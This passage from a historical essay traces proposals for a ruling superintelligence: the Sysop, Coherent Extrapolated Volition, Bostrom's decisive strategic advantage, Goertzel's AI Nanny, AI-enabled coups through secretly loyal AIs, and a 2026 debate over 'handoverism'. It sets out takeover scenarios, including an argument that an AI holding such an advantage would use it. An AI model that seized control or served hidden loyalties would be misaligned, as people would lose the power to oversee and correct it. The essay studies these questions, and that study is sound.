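Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI could satisfy the happiness rule with a drug, or with quintillions of tiny mannequins that looked happy. The rule would seem to work until the AI was strong enough to replace people. Hibbard expected an intelligent machine to develop its simple starting values into a richer idea of long-term human happiness, but his rule doesn't guarantee this. The part about computing power doesn't have that weakness, because an inspector can count chips without understanding an AI's goals. Yudkowsky had given a reason for it himself when he said he feared that people with "truly insane amounts of computing power" might create an AI they didn't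 understand.

The two men also assumed different takeoff speeds. Hibbard expected years or decades between the first intelligent machines and the singularity, which would give voters time to become frightened and governments time to act. He agreed that regulation would come too late if the transition happened quickly. Yudkowsky was willing to call the matter "ordinary politics" if AIs could not rapidly improve themselves.

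### Who would stop first?

Yudkowsky objected to any delay mainly because he thought it would stop the wrong people, affecting universities and nonprofits before companies, companies before armies, and democracies before rogue states. Ames thought a delay was impractical because millions of computers were spread around the world.

A simple model shows when Yudkowsky's argument holds. Suppose ten projects are equally likely to finish first. Four are careful and would each have a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and six are careless and would each have a 50% chance. The overall risk is 34%. If a ban stops three careful projects, the risk rises to 44%. If it stops three careless ones instead, the risk falls to 27%. But the delay may also give researchers time to make the projects safer. If they halved the risk of every project, even a ban that stopped three careful ones would lower the overall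 risk to 22%.

Hibbard thought a well-enforced law would mainly hinder the careless. Outlaws would have to hide their computers and staff, while a government project could offer talented designers enormous resources. Informers would also expose some outlaws. Leitl likewise considered it wildly optimistic to think a loner could build a seed AI without leaving traces.

They were right about the leading projects, which now need data centres that are very hard to hide. Hibbard's numbers have held up less well. A single H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which was his limit for an entire AI. He suggested that ordinary users would need no more than 10¹² operations a second in any one chip, but many phones now exceed that. The limit would have to rise as hardware improved to avoid restricting everyday computing. But if programmers also found ways to build the same AI with less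 computing, the limit would have to fall to remain safe, and eventually no single number could meet both requirements.

Hibbard wrote that enforcing the limit would be necessary only until the singularity, when the AIs, which he hoped would be safe, would take over the task. He too expected machines to keep order eventually, but he wanted an elected government to decide what those machines would value.

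## What became of the scenario after its authors set it aside?

By the time Hibbard proposed his inspectors in 2003, the people who had invented the Sysop no longer wanted to talk about it. They still wanted to build a Friendly AI that could take charge if necessary, but had stopped describing what it would do once in charge.

### The withdrawal

At first the change was partly about publicity. In August 2001 Sandberg warned that critics could use the scenario to portray transhumanists as movie mad scientists who wanted a computer to rule the world. Atkins (2001), in *Sysops and enlightened despots*, replied that the institute had "pretty much wiped out all references to this" on its website months earlier, and that "the new meme is 'Transition Guide'." But *Creating Friendly AI*, from that June, still discussed the Sysop at length.

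In the original scenario, the Transition Guide was the machine that decided whether to create a Sysop. Discussing only the Guide meant that no one had to picture life under whatever it decided.

Yudkowsky gave a different reason for dropping the scenario in June 2002, while arguing with Leitl about absolute enforcement. He thought it made people imagine a tribal chief, which stopped them from understanding Friendly AI. In *fluffy funny or hungry beaver?*, Yudkowsky (2002) wrote that he had already stopped discussing the scenario, that only "inertia from earlier online writings" kept it going, and that he "should never have raised the damn subject in the first place."

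Yudkowsky also said a Friendly AI might be weaker than most minds around it and still be Friendly. His team would build a seed AI that could serve as a singleton if it had to, but he thought human-level minds should not decide whether it would. Leitl answered that anyone who builds the decision-maker is certainly making a decision too. Yudkowsky replied that he would not be exerting "undue influence" over it. He still had to explain how an AI could settle humanity's future without relying on its programmers' opinions.

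### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

Yudkowsky answered in May 2004 with *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV). In it, he joked that the document shouldn't become badly out of date until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight.

"Volition" here means what a person would want if they understood the situation. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. He has decided on box A, but his volition is to have box B. Yudkowsky proposed that the first superintelligence should do something similar for the whole of humanity, in three steps:

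1. It works out what each person would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the person they wished to be, and had grown up further together with everyone else.
2. It looks for wishes on which these improved versions of people agree.
3. It replaces its own program with whatever those shared wishes support.

Yudkowsky named three things that could go wrong in the first step. "Spread" means that the prediction could come out in many different ways, "muddle" means that the person's wishes contradict one another, and "distance" means that the result would be hard to explain to the person as they are now. He wanted the AI to require much less agreement to prevent something than to impose something specific.

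That rule depends on what counts as imposing, and someone has to decide that before counting who agrees. Suppose the AI needs nine tenths of humanity to agree before it makes a change, but only a third to stop one. Just over a tenth of humanity could keep a cruel polis open if closing it counts as a change, while a third could close it if leaving it open counts as the act that needs approval.

CEV was also supposed to give people less reason to fight over the first AI. A religious believer and an atheist might both accept it, because each expects that people who knew more would agree with them. But this works only while both remain confident. A believer who suspects that people who knew more would reject their faith has as much reason to fight as before.

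CEV does not rule out a Sysop, since people might in principle want one on reflection, but it changes who makes the choice. Under the 2001 proposal, the AI would have judged for itself whether people needed a Sysop, using its programmers' working assumption about individual wishes. Under CEV, the AI would predict what people would choose, without asking them. The Sysop would at least have offered uploading to real people, although only after the machines had covered the Earth.

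The minds a torturer might create are less securely protected under CEV. The Sysop's rules protected any conscious being directly, but under CEV the AI consults only humans. It would protect other minds only if improved humans would want it to, which seems likely but is not guaranteed.

### The AI that vanishes

In December 2008, during his debate with Hanson about growth, Yudkowsky published *What I Think, If Not Why* (Yudkowsky, 2008), which listed his positions without defending them. He guessed that a good superintelligence should set up a world with better rules and then fade into the background, "silent as the laws of Nature once were", before vanishing once nobody needed it.

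He called himself strongly individualistic and wrote that his most painful memories were of people who thought they knew better than he did and acted on his behalf. But he regarded this picture as "only the thought of my mind that is merely human" and said he was barred from programming it into the AI. He had answered Fehlinger the same way in 2001, saying that nobody would program a Sysop to shut itself down.

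| | Sysop, 2001 | CEV, 2004 | The 2008 picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who settles what the future is like? | The AI, by its own judgement of the facts and of people's interests | What people would agree on after reflection | The same process, with Yudkowsky guessing at the result |
| What does the AI do afterwards? | Controls all matter and blocks coercion | Whatever the new program requires | Sets better rules, then stays out of sight |
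| How long does it last? | Until it concludes that people no longer need it | As long as the agreed wishes require | Until people no longer need it |
| Who can stop it? | Nobody, except by persuading it | Perhaps one person, with a single veto before it starts | Yudkowsky names nobody |

In 2004, Yudkowsky considered a single veto as a safeguard. A "Last Judge" would look at the predicted result and could reject it but not ask for changes.

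An AI that vanishes answers the objection that people would live under a permanent master. But if the better rules depend on consent, somebody has to keep judging hard cases after the AI is gone. Before leaving, the AI would also have to be sure that nobody would ever again build a dangerous superintelligence. That danger remains as long as people have computers and curiosity, so an AI that leaves only when nobody needs it might never leave.

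Hanson thought the approach was still a takeover. He replied that an AI devoted to humanity's considered wishes would express its builder's love, perhaps a superior love, but that many people would see the attempt to put it in control as "an act of war against them". Yudkowsky compared himself to someone who volunteers to cut a pie into equal shares, who he said is not on the same moral level as someone who seizes the pie. This defends him against the charge of selfishness, but not against the complaint that nobody had asked him to take on that role.

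Yudkowsky had also become much more pessimistic. In 2002 he told Leitl that it was "by no means the 'default' assumption" that someone clever enough to build a seed AI would get it wrong. In 2008 he wrote that the default result of rapid self-improvement was an unfriendly AI whose values would eventually become permanently fixed. Goertzel (2015), in a review called *Superintelligence*, recalled that people around the institute in its early days expected Yudkowsky to solve the problem any day, but later hoped only to build a community of researchers who might solve it together.

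### Decisive strategic advantage

The book Goertzel was reviewing, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), brought the singleton to a much wider audience. In 2005 Bostrom had listed many routes to one, including a world republic and a shared moral code. In the book he concentrated on the route through AI. The crucial step on that route is for a project to gain what he called a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination.

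Like the Sysop's supporters, Bostrom thought the chance of a single winner depended on the speed of the takeoff. He expected one winner if the takeoff took days or less and several if it took decades, and thought that a takeoff of months or years could end either way.

Whoever has such an advantage might not use it to become a singleton. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until 1949, but it did not try to conquer the world. In 1946 it proposed an international agency to control atomic energy, and the Soviet Union rejected the proposal. Bostrom argued that human organisations hold back because they fear losing what they already have, are unsure of their own strength, and have leaders who must worry about whether subordinates will obey.

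A calculation shows how much the first reason matters. Suppose a power owns 20% of the world's resources and can attack to try to take the rest, but will be left with 1% if it fails. If it values every unit of resources equally, it should attack whenever its chance of success is above about 19%. If instead each doubling of its resources is worth the same to it, as is roughly true of people and money, it should attack only above 65%. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence was more likely than a government to value every unit equally, and that it would have less trouble with disobedient subordinates. He therefore expected an AI with a decisive advantage to use it.

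Goertzel thought nearly all the book's main ideas had appeared earlier, in a blunter form, in Yudkowsky's writing. He accepted that the arguments had some logical foundation, but complained that people treated proof that a disaster was possible as proof that it was likely. Bostrom's definition can be misused in the same way, because it specifies what a project would need to take over but not how likely any project is to get it.

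### A guardian with a time limit

Goertzel had his own proposal for a machine in charge. In a 2012 paper, he asked whether humanity should build an "AI Nanny" to delay the singularity until people understood it better. It would be somewhat, but not vastly, more intelligent than humans, with access to surveillance systems worldwide and control of a large force of robots.

Its goals would include ending disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods, and preventing technologies that threatened its work. It would also have strong inhibitions against changing its goals, against rapidly increasing its own intelligence, and against doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. Within 200 years it would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI.

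The Nanny would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense for as long as it lasted. Unlike the Sysop's builders, the Nanny's would write its task and limits into it, an approach Yudkowsky had come to reject. The Nanny would also hold people back, whereas the Sysop was supposed to make anyone who asked superintelligent.

The limits conflict with each other. To stop a secret project that might become superintelligent, the Nanny has to be at least as capable as that project, so it may need to improve itself faster than its inhibition allows. The inhibition also helps only if the Nanny understands it as its builders did. Keeping the Nanny's intelligence more modest makes its mistakes easier to notice, but not necessarily easier to correct, because it would control the robots.

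The time limit reduces the total risk but doesn't remove it. If the Nanny had a 1% chance of going permanently wrong in each decade, the risk over 200 years would be about 18%. After that, people would still have to decide which AI should rule them, although they would have had two centuries to study the question.

Yudkowsky later moved in a similar direction. By about 2016 he thought that CEV was too ambitious for the first powerful AI. He wanted that AI to carry out a limited task that would prevent anyone from building a dangerous one, and to leave other decisions about the future for later. This plan keeps the Sysop's first job, which was prevention, and drops nearly all the others.

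### A few people with obedient machines

All these plans assume that the main danger is an AI that does something its makers did not intend. In the survey *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) noted that advanced AI might give "overwhelming military, economic, or political power" to whoever controlled it, but they chose to focus on accidents. In 2003 Yudkowsky had dismissed the fear of AIs that serve their owners' ambitions, because he thought such owners would lose control of their AIs.

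In April 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined what might happen if they did not lose control. Their report, *AI-Enabled Coups*, describes three ways in which a small group could seize power:

- **Open loyalty.** A head of state or company replaces soldiers, officials and staff with AIs that obey only the leader.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone trains AIs to serve them while appearing to serve everyone, and other organisations then adopt those AIs.
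- **Exclusive access.** A few people have sole use of AIs that are far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons.

Seizing power has always required many people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, but the elite troops they counted on would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Replacing soldiers with obedient machines would remove this protection against coups.

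Davidson and colleagues wanted developers to train AIs to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check them for hidden loyalties, and share powerful abilities among several institutions. An AI that obeys every order can serve a tyrant, but one trained to refuse unlawful orders has to decide which orders are lawful. If it also runs the army, its judgement may settle who governs. Such AIs become more like a Sysop as they protect a constitution from people more reliably.

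### The dispute of November 2026

In 2026 people began to argue publicly about giving AI such a role on purpose. Dean Ball, an executive at OpenAI, told an audience at Harvard in October that the AI industry had silently accepted a future in which machines increasingly run companies and governments. "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," he said, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Ball (2026) published the lecture in November as *The Silent Consensus*, noting that the views were his own.

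The view he attacked is usually called "handoverism". Parekh (2026), in *AI: 'Handoverism'*, credits the clearest definition to the essayist Scott Alexander. Alexander distinguishes it from "successionism", the belief that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even at humans' expense. Handoverists put human interests first, but think putting aligned AIs in control may be the best way to serve them.

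Alexander defended several versions of a handover. In the most extreme, people first become confident that a godlike AI shares their values. Alexander would then prefer to let the AI decide where it and humanity should go, and he suggested prompting it with "please arrange the world as you see fit". This goes further than CEV, because the AI would not even have to work out what people would want on reflection.

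In *Handing over humanity*, the biologist and writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) quoted him in order to disagree. She asked how anyone could establish that such an AI was benevolent, and what part the consent of most of humanity played. She described the promised future as a comfortable life in "a civilisation whose direction is no longer ours to decide". Someone building AI at a large laboratory had told her that this was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option after superintelligence. Teslo's impression, from conversations during her first weeks in San Francisco, was that 30–40% of the AI safety community outside the laboratories held some version of this view.

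The heads of the companies joined in later that month. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and often should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Their usual example was the self-driving car. They argued that people should drive much less once it is clearly safer than a human driver. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

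Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the same day. In a post that Castro (2026) quotes in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to "surrender human free will". He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and distinguished letting AI govern from letting it finish a task such as designing a cancer drug. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that he also accused his rivals of repeating slogans "without actually doing anything different in their products".

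Not everyone accepted the denial. The Straits Times (2026), in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*, noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. In February he had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, though he had also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thought it reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supported a handover, and pointed to more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. But the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the denial consistent with everything Amodei had said in public.

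The two earlier remarks and the denial are compatible if AI can take over tasks without taking over government, just as a passenger in a self-driving car still chooses the destination. But Sotala and Yampolskiy had described how AIs that begin as obedient tools might make more and more of the decisions until people can no longer replace them. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic said that its model Claude was already writing over 90% of the company's code in September. Amodei thought there might have to be limits on letting AI build its own successors.

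The rivals who defended human control had the same problem, since they sell systems that automate the same kinds of work. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, did outline a plan in which people would use trustworthy AIs to monitor the others and keep any hostile ones too weak to endanger the world. Mowshowitz objected that this would require capping the speed of progress, and that Barak did not know how to do that.

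Mowshowitz thought every alternative to a handover was either worse or "severely unstable". Atkins had defended the Sysop in much the same way in 2001, but Mowshowitz added the possibility of not building superintelligence at all, which Atkins had left out.

In 2000 Yudkowsky hoped that people would deploy a Sysop as soon as they had one. He now wants an international ban on developing superintelligence, which he and Nate Soares called for in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
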